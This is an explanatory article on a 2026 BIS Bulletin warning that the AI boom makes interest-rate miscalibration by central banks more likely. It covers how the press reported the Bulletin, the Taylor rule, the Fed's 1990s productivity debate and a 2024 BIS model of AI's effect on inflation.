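# The July 2026 BIS warning that the AI boom makes interest-rate errors more likely

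## The July 2026 warning and the ideas it rests on

On 28 July 2026 the economists Iñaki Aldasoro, Leonardo Gambacorta, Enisse Kharroubi and Matthias Rottner published *AI and the global economy*, a six-page paper on what the boom in artificial intelligence (AI) means for central banks. All four work for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, Switzerland, and their paper is BIS Bulletin No 130 ("the Bulletin").

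Aldasoro and colleagues argue that the AI boom is already adding to demand, because firms are spending heavily on data centres, chips and software, and the rise in AI shares has made some households richer and more willing to spend. AI may later raise productivity and so increase what economies can supply, but nobody knows by how much or when. Central banks use figures on growth, jobs and prices to judge whether demand is above or below what the economy can supply, and those figures are hard to interpret when both are changing. The researchers conclude that this raises the risk of "policy miscalibration", in which a central bank misreads the economy and sets its interest rate too low or too high.

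This is a fairly guarded claim about risk. The four economists put no probability on either error, do not say which is more likely and do not estimate how large a mistake might be. Most of their six pages document the boom, covering investment and its financing, trade, share prices, and early signs in productivity and jobs. The argument about interest rates takes up two short paragraphs near the end. The strength of the warning therefore depends on the evidence about the boom and on some standard economics that the Bulletin assumes.

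### Who issued the warning, and how the press reported it

Journalists often call the BIS the central bank for central banks. It dates from 1930 and belongs to 63 central banks, whose countries account for about 95% of world gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces), according to the BIS. It provides them with banking services, research and a forum for meetings, but does not set any country's interest rates. The BIS describes its research Bulletins as short notes on current events, and each one carries a notice that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the BIS or its member central banks.

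That notice is worth taking literally here, because the owners of the BIS are the institutions that might make the mistakes in question. Still, the authors' views do not seem far from the institution's. They thank Pablo Hernández de Cos, the head of the BIS, for his comments, and he made a similar point on 10 September. He said that AI does not change what central banks are for but makes economies harder to interpret, according to Reuters' *AI boom poses new financial stability risks, BIS head says* (2026).

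A month before the Bulletin, the BIS had also warned in its own name about a different danger from the boom. Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026) reports the BIS's argument that the AI build-out resembles earlier investment booms in canals, railways and the internet, which drew in more money than near-term returns justified and ended in painful busts. Such a bust can happen even if central banks judge the economy perfectly.

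Much of the coverage on 28 July blurred the distinction between the authors and the BIS. Marc Jones's Reuters article, *BIS says AI boom risks clouding central banks' inflation signals*, attributes every statement to "the BIS" and names none of the four economists. It also says the BIS stopped short of policy recommendations, although the Bulletin mildly recommends a gradual approach that follows the data. Axios' *Why AI makes central banking tougher* names and quotes the authors but goes further than they do, saying that central banks that set rates too high could "accidentally engineer a recession". The Bulletin's phrase is "unnecessarily restrictive conditions", which could mean anything from slightly slower growth to a slump. The trade press stayed closer to the text. Central Banking's *Monetary policy missteps more likely amid AI boom* credits the four authors and keeps to the language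 of risk.

That afternoon, the Russian news site Lenta.ru published a short summary, *Экономисты предупредили о возможных ошибках в изменении ключевых ставок из-за бума ИИ* (2026), which linked to a Financial Times article as its source. The summary opens with the risk of interest-rate mistakes and mentions it alongside the current debates about AI at the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) and the European Central Bank. The Bulletin doesn't discuss either institution.

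Two Chinese sites strayed furthest from the original. 金融界's *"央行的央行"警告* (2026) calls miscalibration the greatest hidden danger to monetary policy worldwide, but the original doesn't rank it that way. 中财网 asks in the headline of *暗示美联储？国际清算银行* (2026) whether the BIS was hinting at the Fed, whose policy meeting fell in the same week. Apart from the timing, nothing in the text supports that reading. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also lists the story in its register of AI incidents and hazards. The entry, OECD's *BIS Warns AI Boom May Obscure Central Banks' Economic Signals* (2026), includes an AI-generated summary that credits the warning to the BIS itself. It carries the label "AI hazard" on the grounds that misjudged interest rates could plausibly do harm, though none has yet occurred.

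### How an interest rate reaches prices

The policy rate is the short-term interest rate that a central bank sets. In the United States, it is a target range for the federal funds rate, which the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Current Stance of Monetary Policy Using a Taylor Rule* describes as the overnight rate at which banks lend to each other. Hardly any households or ordinary firms borrow at that rate, but it matters because it affects the rates they do pay.

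When the central bank raises its policy rate, banks pay more for short-term money and charge more for mortgages, car loans and business credit. Some families put off buying a house, and some firms shelve plans for a factory that would have been profitable at the old rate. Share and house prices tend to weaken, which makes their owners spend more cautiously. The currency often strengthens, making imports cheaper. As total spending grows more slowly, firms find it harder to raise prices without losing customers, workers find it harder to win large pay rises, and inflation eases. A cut in the policy rate has the opposite effects.

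Most of these decisions depend on the real, or inflation-adjusted, interest rate, which is the stated rate minus the inflation that borrowers expect. A loan at 5% is expensive if prices are flat and close to free if prices are rising by 5% a year, because the borrower repays in money that has lost value.

All of this takes time. Many borrowers have fixed-rate loans and are unaffected until they renew. A company halfway through building a data centre will normally finish it. Employers tend to set wages once a year, and many firms revise their prices about as often. Economists commonly estimate that a change in the policy rate takes a year or two to have its full effect on inflation. A central bank that waits until inflation has clearly risen is therefore late, so it has to act on a forecast. That forecast relies on data that arrive with a lag and are later revised, as the Congressional Research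 Service notes in *Monetary Policy and the Taylor Rule*.

### Demand shocks and supply shocks

Economists divide the surprises that hit an economy into demand shocks, which change spending at given prices, and supply shocks, which change the cost or capacity of production. The distinction is useful because the two types affect economic statistics differently.

| What happens | Example | Output | Inflation |
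|---|---|---|---|
| Demand rises | Firms rush to build data centres | Up | Up |
| Demand falls | Households save more because they fear for their jobs | Down | Down |
| Supply expands | Staff get more done in each hour | Up | Down |
| Supply contracts | Energy becomes dearer | Down | Up |

A surge in demand is simple for a central bank to handle, because output and inflation are both too high and a higher policy rate lowers both. When supply contracts, the bank faces a trade-off, because raising the rate to contain prices deepens the loss of output. It may prefer to wait if it thinks the price rise is temporary. When supply expands, the economy can grow faster without inflation, and a bank that treats this growth as overheating will slow it unnecessarily.

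The United States had an example of contracting supply in the summer of 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Recent Economic and Financial Developments* (2026) traces the rise in US inflation to higher tariffs on imported goods in 2025 and then to a jump in energy prices in March 2026, after the conflict in the Middle East began. The summary of the Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), which went to Congress on 10 July, also mentions strong growth in labour productivity and a considerable rise in capital investment. In the table's terms, this is evidence that supply was contracting in some places and expanding in others while demand was also rising, so the figures were already hard to interpret before AI added its own effects.

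AI belongs in several rows of the table at once. Investment, exports of AI hardware and spending by people whose shares have gone up all raise demand. Productivity gains, if they come, expand supply. Higher demand and higher supply both raise output, but they push inflation in opposite directions. Fast growth with steady inflation could therefore come from small increases in both demand and supply or from large increases in both, and an observer cannot tell which. If the investment boom ended, an economy with small increases would slow down only a little, while one with large increases would be left with a great deal of new capacity and too few buyers.

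Aldasoro and colleagues add two complications. The fear of losing a job to AI could make households spend less and accept smaller pay rises, so the demand side need not push in one direction only. Timing matters too: AI could raise inflation for a while and only later become disinflationary, that is, slow the rate at which prices rise. (Disinflation is different from deflation, in which prices actually fall.)

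### Four quantities that nobody can observe

To decide whether growth is too fast, a central bank needs something to compare it with. The usual benchmarks are these:

- *Potential output* is the most an economy can produce without pushing inflation up.
- The *output gap* is actual output minus potential output, as a percentage of potential output. A positive gap means that the economy is overheating, a negative one that workers and machines are standing idle.
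- The *natural rate of interest*, which economists write r\* and pronounce "r-star", is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy.
- The *natural rate of unemployment* is the lowest unemployment rate consistent with stable inflation. It is above zero because people need time to find a new job, and because the skills of those looking for work do not always match the vacancies.

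Statisticians cannot measure potential output directly, because it is what the economy could have produced without setting off inflation. Nor can they directly measure r\*, the natural rate of unemployment, or the output gap, which depends on potential output. Economists have to infer all four from the way inflation, output and employment behave. If inflation holds steady, the output gap is probably near zero. But tariffs and oil prices also affect inflation, so the inference is imprecise even in quiet times.

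Economists do not even fully agree on what to estimate. *How Useful Are Taylor Rules for Monetary Policy?* (1999), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, equates potential GDP with the economy's long-run sustainable trend. The Philadelphia Fed, another regional Fed bank, uses a model in which the benchmark is the output of an imaginary economy where prices and wages adjust without friction. A new technology can change the second benchmark as soon as it makes firms more productive, but a trend estimated from past data takes years to reflect the change. Two competent economists could therefore report output gaps with opposite signs for the same AI boom.

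When Fed staff chart the prescriptions of different interest-rate formulas in the Federal Reserve's *Policy Rules and How Policymakers Use Them*, they estimate r\*, which cannot be observed, from a survey of private forecasters. They take the forecasters' long-term forecast for the rate on three-month Treasury bills and subtract their long-term forecast for inflation. The explainer, which dates from 2018, well before the present AI boom, lists new technologies among the changes that make potential output, the natural rate of unemployment and the neutral interest rate hard to measure. Such changes also make it hard to separate lasting shifts in the economy from passing ones. Aldasoro and colleagues contend that AI may now be shifting the natural rates of interest and unemployment, which makes an old measurement problem worse.

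### The Taylor rule

Economists have a compact way of showing how these quantities bear on an interest-rate decision. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, proposed a formula for the federal funds rate that now goes by his name. In current notation it is

$$i = r^{*} + \pi + 0.5\,(\pi - 2) + 0.5\,y$$

where

- $i$ is the policy rate that the formula prescribes, in per cent;
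- $r^{*}$ is the natural rate of interest, which Taylor fixed at 2%, close to the trend growth rate he assumed for the US economy;
- $\pi$ is inflation over the previous four quarters, in per cent, as a stand-in for the inflation people expect;
- 2 is the inflation target, in per cent;
- $y$ is the output gap, in per cent.

The first two terms give the neutral setting, the rate at which policy neither stimulates nor restrains. The third raises the rate when inflation is above target and lowers it when inflation is below, and the fourth does the same for output. Because $\pi$ appears twice, a rise in inflation raises the prescribed rate by one and a half times as much. The rule is designed this way because if the policy rate rose only as much as inflation, the real rate would not change and the increase would not restrain spending.

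Taylor based the general shape of the formula on simulations. He ran a model of the seven largest advanced economies under different policies and also drew on other researchers' comparison of nine multi-country models. In that comparison, rules that responded directly to prices and output kept both steadier than rules that targeted the exchange rate or the money supply. The models differed on how strong the response should be. Taylor chose 0.5 for both weights largely because round numbers are easy to discuss, and he was surprised by how well the formula matched the Fed's actual decisions between 1987 and 1992. The main exception was 1987, when the Fed eased after the stock-market crash.

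Nobody can observe two of the inputs, $r^{*}$ and $y$. An error in the estimate of $r^{*}$ changes the prescribed rate by the full size of the error, and an error in the output gap changes it by half the size of the error. Taylor did not think that anyone could apply the formula mechanically, partly because judging potential output requires predicting productivity, the share of people who want to work, and changes in the natural rate of unemployment. AI could plausibly affect all three.

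Central banks therefore use such formulas as a reference point. The Fed's policy committee consults several of them along with much other information, and the full report that the Federal Reserve (2026) sent to Congress in July has a box on the subject. The versions differ mainly in their weights. The "balanced-approach" rule doubles the weight on the output gap, so it relies more on the most uncertain number. The Atlanta Fed has a web page where visitors can build their own Taylor rule.

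One variant, the "first-difference" rule, needs no estimate of $r^{*}$ or potential output, neither of which can be observed. The central bank starts from last quarter's policy rate and adjusts it according to how far inflation is from target and how much output has grown over the past year. The Federal Reserve says research suggests that rules of this type typically make employment and inflation more variable, unless policymakers' estimates of $r^{*}$ and potential output are seriously wrong. An AI boom could plausibly make those estimates seriously wrong, which makes the rule look more attractive than usual. But the rule treats all growth alike, so a central bank that followed it would respond in the same way to a year of fast growth from better technology and a year of fast growth from overspending.

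## The 1990s: interest rates during the last technology boom

American policymakers last had to tell good growth from overspending during a technology boom in the second half of the 1990s, when firms were investing heavily in computers, software and telecommunications. Their debate is unusually well documented because the Fed releases verbatim transcripts of meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets the US policy rate, after about five years. Anderson and Kliesen (2011) used these transcripts in *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* to follow the debate from 1992 to 2001. The committee's voters are the Fed's governors in Washington and some of the presidents of the regional Fed banks, and Alan Greenspan chaired it throughout the decade.

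The committee chose not to raise rates in the summer and autumn of 1996, although standard models implied that it should, and inflation still fell. By 2000 most members accepted that productivity growth had sped up, but by then they saw this as a reason to raise rates.

In the table, unemployment and core inflation (consumer prices without food and energy) are annual averages. The last column gives the Fed staff's estimates of trend productivity growth, which Anderson and Kliesen took from the meeting records.

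| Year | Policy rate at year-end | Unemployment | Core inflation | Staff estimate of trend productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 5.5% | 5.6% | 3.0% | 1 to 1½% |
| 1996 | 5.25% | 5.4% | 2.7% | 1 to 1½% |
| 1997 | 5.5% | 4.9% | 2.4% | 1 to 1½% |
| 1998 | 4.75% | 4.5% | 2.3% | 1½% (May) |
| 1999 | 5.5% | 4.2% | 2.1% | 1.9% (March), 2¼% (May) |
| 2000 | 6.5% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 3% (February), 3½% (August) |
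| 2001 | 1.75% | 4.7% | 2.6% | 3¾% (projected in August 2000) |

Contrary to expectations, core inflation drifted down while unemployment fell for five years. The staff's estimate of trend productivity barely moved until 1998 and then more than doubled in about two years.

### The dispute of 1996

The Fed raised its policy rate by three percentage points in the year from February 1994, and Kliesen found that Fed staff modestly but repeatedly overpredicted inflation during that period. By the summer of 1996, the Fed had cut the rate to about 5.25% and the economy was speeding up again.

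The case for raising interest rates rested on estimates of the natural rate of unemployment. The usual estimate was about 6%, according to the Washington Monthly. The Harvard economist Martin Feldstein put it at 6.23% and thought the chance that he was wrong was "quite low", according to CEPR (2016), a Washington think tank. Actual unemployment was 5.6% in May, 5.3% in June and 5.1% in August. If those estimates were right, employers were competing for too few workers, so pay would soon rise faster and prices would follow.

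Laurence Meyer, an economic forecaster who became a Fed governor in June 1996, had used a similar estimate for years in his own business. In his memoir, *Inside the FOMC*, he describes arriving at his first meeting in July to find the staff worried about overheating. They estimated that the economy had grown at about 3% a year in the first half of 1996, while potential output was growing at 2%. Greenspan disagreed with their forecasts of inflation and productivity. Meyer was surprised by how strongly Greenspan backed the idea that computers had changed how fast the economy could grow without overheating, and was not convinced by it.

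Many outsiders expected a rate rise. On 13 September the Mail & Guardian called one virtually certain and reported that most of the regional Fed presidents did not believe the world had changed very much. Eleven days later the committee voted 11 to 1 to leave rates unchanged.

Meyer and Janet Yellen, then also a governor and later Fed chair, both voted with Greenspan at that September meeting. Later accounts often say the two pressed him for higher rates, and they may have done so in private. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (1996) for the meeting name only one dissenter, Gary Stern of the Minneapolis Fed, who argued that long periods of tight labour markets had eventually led to rising inflation. A few other members, unnamed in the minutes, could have voted for a slight rise but did not think it urgent.

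New technology also mattered less to the vote than it seems to have in retrospect. Members generally agreed that inflation was more likely to rise than to fall, and they kept a formal leaning towards higher rates. They waited because they expected any pickup in inflation to be small and gradual, thought the existing rate was not far from where it should settle, and worried that markets might overreact to a change of direction. Some attributed slow pay growth to workers' fear of losing their jobs, which could easily fade and could hold down pay even without productivity gains. Greenspan (1996) had also been cautious in public, asking in testimony to Congress in July whether the economy had entered an era in which inflation no longer threatened it in the old way, and answering no.

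### Greenspan's evidence

Greenspan had been working on the idea in private for years. Anderson and Kliesen trace it to a meeting in December 1992, when he suggested that firms had gained little from years of buying computers because they lacked the software to use them, and that the software had now arrived. In December 1995 he drew a parallel with electrification, citing the economist Paul David. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because their owners first had to reorganise production around them. Greenspan offered this as a hypothesis and said it might take five to ten years to know whether it was right.

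The official productivity figures gave him no support. But he thought that they were inconsistent with figures on pay, prices and profits, and the reasoning is simple enough to set out. Over any year, approximately,

$$\Delta p = \Delta w - \Delta q + \Delta m$$

where

- $\Delta p$ is the rise in the prices firms charge, in per cent;
- $\Delta w$ is the rise in hourly pay;
- $\Delta q$ is the rise in output per hour, that is, productivity;
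- $\Delta m$ is the change in the markup of prices over the labour cost of each unit of output.

This is bookkeeping, so it holds whatever causes inflation. If pay rises quickly, prices rise slowly and markups hold steady, productivity must be growing.

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (1996), published that December, hourly pay outside farming rose by 3.7% in the year to the third quarter of 1996, prices by 1.4% and measured productivity by only 0.3%. All three figures could be correct only if the markup fell by about 2% that year. Yet Greenspan had told Congress in July that profit margins were holding up much later in the expansion than usual. If the markup was steady, the same pay and price figures imply productivity growth of about 2.3%.

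Output is easier to measure at non-financial corporations, so their figures served as a check. Their hourly pay also rose by 3.7%, but their measured productivity grew by 2.2%, their prices rose by 1% and their profit per unit of output rose by 3.6%. These figures are close to what Greenspan believed was happening across the whole economy.

The inference is not certain, because the markup also has to cover interest, depreciation and taxes, so it can shrink without hurting profits. At non-financial corporations it fell by about half a per cent while profits rose, but that is much less than two per cent.

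At the Federal Reserve's November 1996 policy meeting (*Transcript of Federal Open Market Committee Meeting*, 1996), Robert Parry of the San Francisco Fed reported that conventional equations linking inflation to unemployment had overpredicted inflation by a wide margin in the latest quarter. Michael Moskow of the Chicago Fed had heard from firms that were adamant they could not raise prices. Strong productivity would explain both observations, but so would cheap imports, and Moskow cited imported steel as one reason steel prices were falling.

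### The services that kept getting worse

If the official figures were wrong, it would help to know where. Greenspan asked the Fed's staff to take the productivity statistics apart, and Slifman and Corrado (1996), in *Decomposition of Productivity and Unit Costs*, did so by subtraction. The government published accounts for business as a whole and for most corporations. Taking one from the other left the unincorporated firms, mainly sole traders and partnerships, which made up just under a quarter of non-farm business. Nearly half of their income came from services. Dividing each group's output by its hours of work gave these annual growth rates:

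| | 1960–73 | 1973–80 | 1980–90 | 1990–96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All non-farm business | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Manufacturing corporations | 2.8% | 2.0% | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| Other non-financial corporations | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Unincorporated firms | 4.8% | −1.9% | −0.5% | −0.5% |

According to these figures, lawyers, doctors, repair shops and similar businesses had been growing less efficient for more than two decades, yet their owners' share of income had held up. Slifman and Corrado thought it unlikely that so many firms could become steadily less efficient and still avoid bankruptcy, let alone stay as profitable as before.

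The two facts were consistent in the accounts because prices had apparently risen by 6.7% a year since 1976 at unincorporated firms, compared with 4% at corporations. Slifman and Corrado suspected that the price statistics were wrong. Customers who cannot go elsewhere might accept such increases in a few trades, but they found it hard to believe that this was happening on such a scale. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing firms' revenue by a price index. If the index rises one percentage point too fast each year, for example because it misses improvements in quality, measured output and productivity grow one point too slowly.

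To judge the size of the problem, they assumed that productivity had been flat in the seventeen service industries where the figures showed a decline. Productivity growth in the whole economy would then have been nearly half a percentage point a year higher over the two decades, and inflation lower by the same amount. Kozicki (1997), in *The Productivity Growth Slowdown*, a Kansas City Fed article, instead treated the weakness in services as real and attributed the long slowdown mainly to stagnating productivity there.

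Greenspan later called the study his key piece of research evidence against an immediate rate rise, according to Anderson and Kliesen. The study undermines confidence in the official figures, but it is weaker evidence for a technological surge, because the implausible decline in the last row of the table is as fast in the 1980s as in the 1990s. An error of constant size understates productivity growth in every year, so it can't by itself explain why inflation began to behave differently in 1996.

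A smaller result in the same paper bears more directly on that question. Economists can measure national output by adding up spending or by adding up income, and the two totals should match. Between 1993 and mid-1996, the income total grew faster than the spending total, and the gap between them swung by over $100 billion. Measured by income, productivity had grown by 1.2% a year since 1990, compared with 0.9% on the usual measure. This difference hinted that the usual measure was missing some recent productivity growth.

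### From patience to a policy rate of 6.5%

In March 1997 the Fed raised its rate by a quarter of a point to 5.5%, as a precaution against strong demand, and then stopped raising it. Productivity at non-financial corporations grew by 3.2% over 1997 and 3.8% over 1998. Hourly pay at these companies rose by 4% in 1998, so the labour cost per unit of output hardly changed, and Greenspan could argue that pay rises of that size would not push up prices.

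In the spring of 1998 the committee was leaning towards another rise, but in August Russia defaulted on its debt, and a large American hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management, then nearly collapsed. The Fed instead cut its rate three times between September and November, to 4.75%. The cuts were meant to calm financial markets and had little to do with productivity.

Share prices soon recovered and spending rose rapidly. Alfred Broaddus of the Richmond Fed pointed out in May 1999 that private domestic demand had grown at an annual rate of 7.5% in the first quarter, far above any reasonable estimate of what the economy could sustain. By this time few members doubted that productivity had improved, but they disagreed about the implications. Over the next year, more of them came to believe that better productivity called for *higher* interest rates.

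Donald Kohn, the Fed's director of monetary affairs, had explained the mechanism to the committee using a staff simulation in which productivity growth rises by one percentage point for a decade. Inflation falls at first because each unit of output costs less to make. But firms immediately invest more to equip themselves for a larger economy, and households spend more because they expect higher incomes, while the extra output arrives only gradually. Demand therefore exceeds supply for a while, and the real interest rate has to rise to prevent inflation, which means that r\* in the Taylor rule has gone up.

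Greenspan had his own version of the argument, which relied mainly on share prices. Faster productivity growth led investors to expect higher profits, which pushed up share prices, which made shareholders spend more. For some time he resisted concluding that interest rates had to rise. In October 1999 he complained that the staff's forecasts always assumed that productivity growth would stop increasing, although it had been increasing by about half a percentage point a year since early 1997. He argued that inflation could be a long way off as long as productivity growth kept increasing. By early 2000 he had concluded that the gap between demand and supply had to close, and that this required higher market interest rates. He also worried that moving too aggressively might "crack" the stock market.

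The Fed raised its rate six times between June 1999 and May 2000, from 4.75% to 6.5%. At the June 2000 meeting, Fed governor Edward Gramlich warned that the Fed might already have done enough. The Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares had peaked in March, and by October 2002 it had lost 78% of its value. Business investment fell, and the economy was in recession from March to November 2001. The Fed cut its rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001.

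Productivity kept growing through the recession, although it normally weakens in one. Anderson and Kliesen think this dispelled the remaining doubts about whether the improvement was real. So investors had been right that the technology was productive, but they had badly overvalued the companies' shares.

### How the figures changed

A data revision in 1996 also weakened Greenspan's case. Less than three weeks after Slifman and Corrado finished their paper, the Bureau of Labor Statistics announced that hours worked outside farming had grown by 2.4% in 1995, rather than the 2% it had previously estimated. More hours for the same output mean lower productivity, and productivity growth for that year was now put at just 0.3%.

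Official forecasters extrapolated from figures like these. In early 1996 the president's Council of Economic Advisers projected productivity growth of 1.2% a year until the end of 2002. Private forecasters in the Philadelphia Fed's survey kept their long-run estimate at around 1.5% until 2000, when they raised it by about a percentage point. In September 1999, *Has the Productivity Boom Finally Arrived?* (Plosser, 1999) still treated the question as open.

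The statistics caught up in stages. In October 1999 the government began to count firms' spending on software as investment, which raised measured output. Around then, Greenspan told the committee that revisions to the 1995–97 data were adding about 0.3 percentage points to recent productivity growth. According to *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (2017), output per hour in US business grew by 3.2% a year between 1995 and 2004, more than twice what the Council of Economic Advisers had expected.

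Over the next eleven years the rate fell back to 1.3%. So the surge was real but temporary, and by August 2000 the Fed's staff, who had underestimated it for years, were slightly overestimating it.

### Good judgement or good luck

On the simplest reading, Greenspan was right about supply and the models were wrong. If the Fed had acted on an estimated natural unemployment rate of 6% in 1996, it would have tried to slow the economy while unemployment was above 5%. Instead, unemployment averaged 4% in 2000, and core inflation was lower than in 1996. Daly (2026), in *The AI Moment?*, credits this to Greenspan's habit of checking official data against detailed figures and reports from firms. Kevin Warsh, a Fed governor from 2006 to 2011, has cited the episode in arguing that AI leaves room for lower interest rates.

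In 1996, however, Greenspan argued for leaving the rate unchanged. It was 5.25%, about 2.5 percentage points above core inflation, which was falling rather than rising as in 2026. The Fed cut rates in 1998 in response to a financial scare. No episode in the decade tested cutting rates in anticipation of productivity gains from a technology.

Luck also did much to hold down inflation. The dollar was strong and the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 depressed world demand, so imports became cheaper. Greenspan acknowledged that falling import prices had reinforced the effect of productivity. Oil was cheap in 1998. The price of computers and other high-tech equipment was falling by 17 to 18% a year in early 1999, compared with about 4% at the start of the decade. The fall in computer prices was only partly luck, though, because it resulted largely from rapidly rising productivity among the firms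 that made chips and computers.

Some of the fall in inflation in the first table came from changes in how it was measured. In November 1996 the Fed's David Stockton told the committee that improvements to the consumer price index had already lowered measured inflation by about 0.2 percentage points compared with the methods of 1994, and that he expected a further reduction of 0.3 points by 1998. These changes could account for as much as half a point of the 0.7-point fall in core inflation between 1995 and 1998. It is still surprising that inflation did not rise over those years.

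Import and energy prices rebounded from 1999, just as unemployment reached its lowest level in thirty years. If luck had been nearly the whole reason for low inflation, core inflation should have jumped, but it rose by about half a percentage point in two years. This is not a clean test, because the Fed was raising rates over much of that time, but it suggests that productivity was a large part of the reason inflation stayed low.

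The more serious criticism concerns demand, because a central bank can be right about supply and still set the wrong interest rate. By May 1999 the emergency of the previous autumn was over, and Meyer asked whether the committee had become optimistic enough about productivity to justify keeping all of the 1998 cuts. The Fed first raised its rate at the end of June. Critics can argue that it judged correctly what the economy could produce but responded too slowly to how much people were spending, and then raised its rate to 6.5% just as the boom was ending. However, an earlier rise of half a point would probably not have restrained investors who expected to double their money.

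### The opposite mistake in the 1970s

Greenspan's opponents had good reason to be cautious, because the Fed had overestimated productivity growth a generation earlier. US business productivity grew by about 3.3% a year until 1973 and by little more than 1% a year after that. Economists did not recognise the slowdown at the time and kept projecting potential output along roughly the old path. When actual output fell short, they concluded that the economy had a great deal of spare capacity.

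In the early 2000s the economist Athanasios Orphanides compared the estimates of economic slack that policymakers had in the 1970s with later ones, and found that the original estimates were much too high. When he put them into a Taylor rule, it prescribed interest rates fairly close to those the Fed had set. He argued that the Fed had followed a reasonable policy with bad data. In separate work, he and Simon van Norden found that revisions to estimates of the US output gap were typically about as large as the gap itself.

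As a rough example, suppose a central bank believes that potential output per hour is growing by 3.3% a year when it is actually growing by 1.2%. After three years, it overestimates potential output by about 6%. The Taylor rule puts a weight of one half on the output gap, so the prescribed interest rate is about three percentage points too low. In the late 1990s, a central bank that believed this growth was 1.2% when it was actually 3.2% would have made nearly the same error in the opposite direction and set its rate about three points too high.

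These figures somewhat overstate the danger, because economists revise their estimates over time and because an error in r\* can offset part of the error in potential output. If r\* moves one for one with trend growth, as Taylor's choice of 2% loosely implies, the bank in the 1970s example also sets its neutral rate two points too high, which offsets most of the initial mistake. The same offset applies to the 1990s. Broaddus and Kohn made this point in another form when they argued that faster productivity growth allows more output but also raises the interest rate needed to keep demand in line with it. The offset stays the same size, but the error in potential output grows every year until somebody notices it.

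Along with bad data, political pressure probably contributed to the inflation of the 1970s. Anderson and Kliesen cite research on the White House tapes showing that President Nixon pressed the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, hard to keep policy loose. A mistaken belief that the economy had spare capacity would have made it easier for Burns to give in. Ending the inflation took a policy rate that approached 20% in the early 1980s and a recession in which unemployment rose above 10%.

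## 2024 to 2026: what economic models say about AI and inflation

In the simulation that Donald Kohn described to the FOMC in the late 1990s, a decade of faster productivity growth lowered inflation at first and later pushed demand above supply. Four BIS economists ran a similar experiment for AI in 2024, in which AI raised productivity equally in two scenarios. Inflation fell at first if households and firms did not expect the gains, and rose immediately if they did.

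### Spending before the gains arrive

People base their spending partly on income they expect to earn later, but the economy can supply only what it can produce now. Suppose everyone learns today that AI will raise annual productivity growth by one percentage point for the next ten years.

1. Households work out that in ten years their incomes will be about 10% higher than they had expected.
2. Most people would rather enjoy some of that money now than live frugally for a decade and lavishly afterwards. They save less or borrow more, and their spending rises by, say, 3% this year.
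3. AI has so far raised what the economy can produce by only 1%.
4. Firms receive more orders than they can comfortably meet, so they raise prices and compete for staff, and inflation goes up.

Now suppose productivity rises by the same 1% this year but nobody expects further gains. Firms' costs fall, while households think they are only slightly better off and spend a little more. Supply grows faster than demand, so inflation falls.

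In the first case, a higher interest rate would persuade households to wait. The rate that keeps demand in line with supply is r\*, and in the simplest textbook model of saving it is

$$r^{*} = \rho + \frac{g}{\sigma}$$

where

- $\rho$ is households' impatience, the return they need before they will put off spending at all;
- $g$ is the growth they expect in their consumption, in per cent a year;
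- $\sigma$ is their willingness to shift spending from one year to another.

If $\sigma$ is 1, each extra percentage point of expected growth raises r\* by one point. If people are less flexible about when they spend and $\sigma$ is 0.5, each extra point raises r\* by two. Firms also push r\* up, because better technology makes new equipment more profitable and they compete for the savings to pay for it.

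The formula uses the growth rate of output, not the level. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, therefore treats as critical the question of whether AI will raise productive capacity once or permanently speed up growth. If AI lifts productivity by 10% over ten years and then has no further effect, the economy stays 10% larger but r\* falls back to where it started.

In such models, inflation also depends on the central bank. If the bank knew r\* and raised its policy rate to match, households would have little reason to spend ahead of supply, and most of the inflation in step 4 would not happen. So a forecast that AI will raise inflation partly depends on the policy rate lagging behind r\*.

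### The 2024 BIS model

*The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation* (Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) studied these effects in a many-industry model of the US economy. Two of the four researchers, Iñaki Aldasoro and Leonardo Gambacorta, later co-wrote the Bulletin. Like the Bulletin, the paper gives its authors' views, not those of the BIS.

They first estimated how much AI would help each industry, building on an existing index. For that index, survey respondents had judged whether each of ten AI applications was useful for each of 52 workplace abilities. A job's score is the average across the abilities it requires, and an industry's score is the average across its jobs. Finance and insurance scored near the top, and agriculture and warehousing near the bottom.

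Firms in the model combine labour, capital and other industries' products, and set their own prices. Households work, consume, save and invest. The government buys goods and moves money between households, and the central bank follows a version of the Taylor rule. The researchers matched the links between industries to US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others.

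The model represents AI as ten years of faster growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour or capital does not explain. Productivity then stays at its new, higher level. To gauge the likely gain, Aldasoro and colleagues cite estimates that AI could add around one percentage point a year to productivity growth over a decade. In the Bulletin, they put the median estimate for TFP at only about half a point. A smaller gain would shrink the effects in the model but would not by itself change their direction.

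When nobody anticipates the gains from AI, inflation falls and the central bank cuts its policy rate. Over time, higher incomes and more profitable investment raise demand, inflation rises moderately above its pre-AI level, and the policy rate ends up higher than it started. When everybody anticipates the gains, inflation rises immediately. Households also consume more at the expense of investment, so investment takes time to pick up and output grows more slowly at first. Aldasoro and colleagues wrote in slides from October 2024 that expectations affect how inflation moves over time but not the level it eventually reaches.

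Inflation also depends on which industries benefit. *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation* finds that, for the same overall gain in productivity, output grows twice as much if AI helps the makers of consumer goods as it does if AI helps the makers of investment goods. An industry's own exposure to AI has little to do with how much it grows in the long run, because cheaper supplies and richer customers matter more. To forecast inflation, a central bank would therefore need to know which industries AI helps, as well as how much it adds to national productivity.

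Both versions of the experiment make extreme assumptions. In one, productivity gains surprise people for ten years in a row, and in the other, people correctly foresee a decade of gains that specialists cannot agree on. Real households are somewhere in between, so inflation could initially rise or fall. The model also treats AI only as a gain in productivity and does not separately include a rush to build data centres before the gains arrive, which would add to demand whatever households expect.

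### From disinflation to inflation

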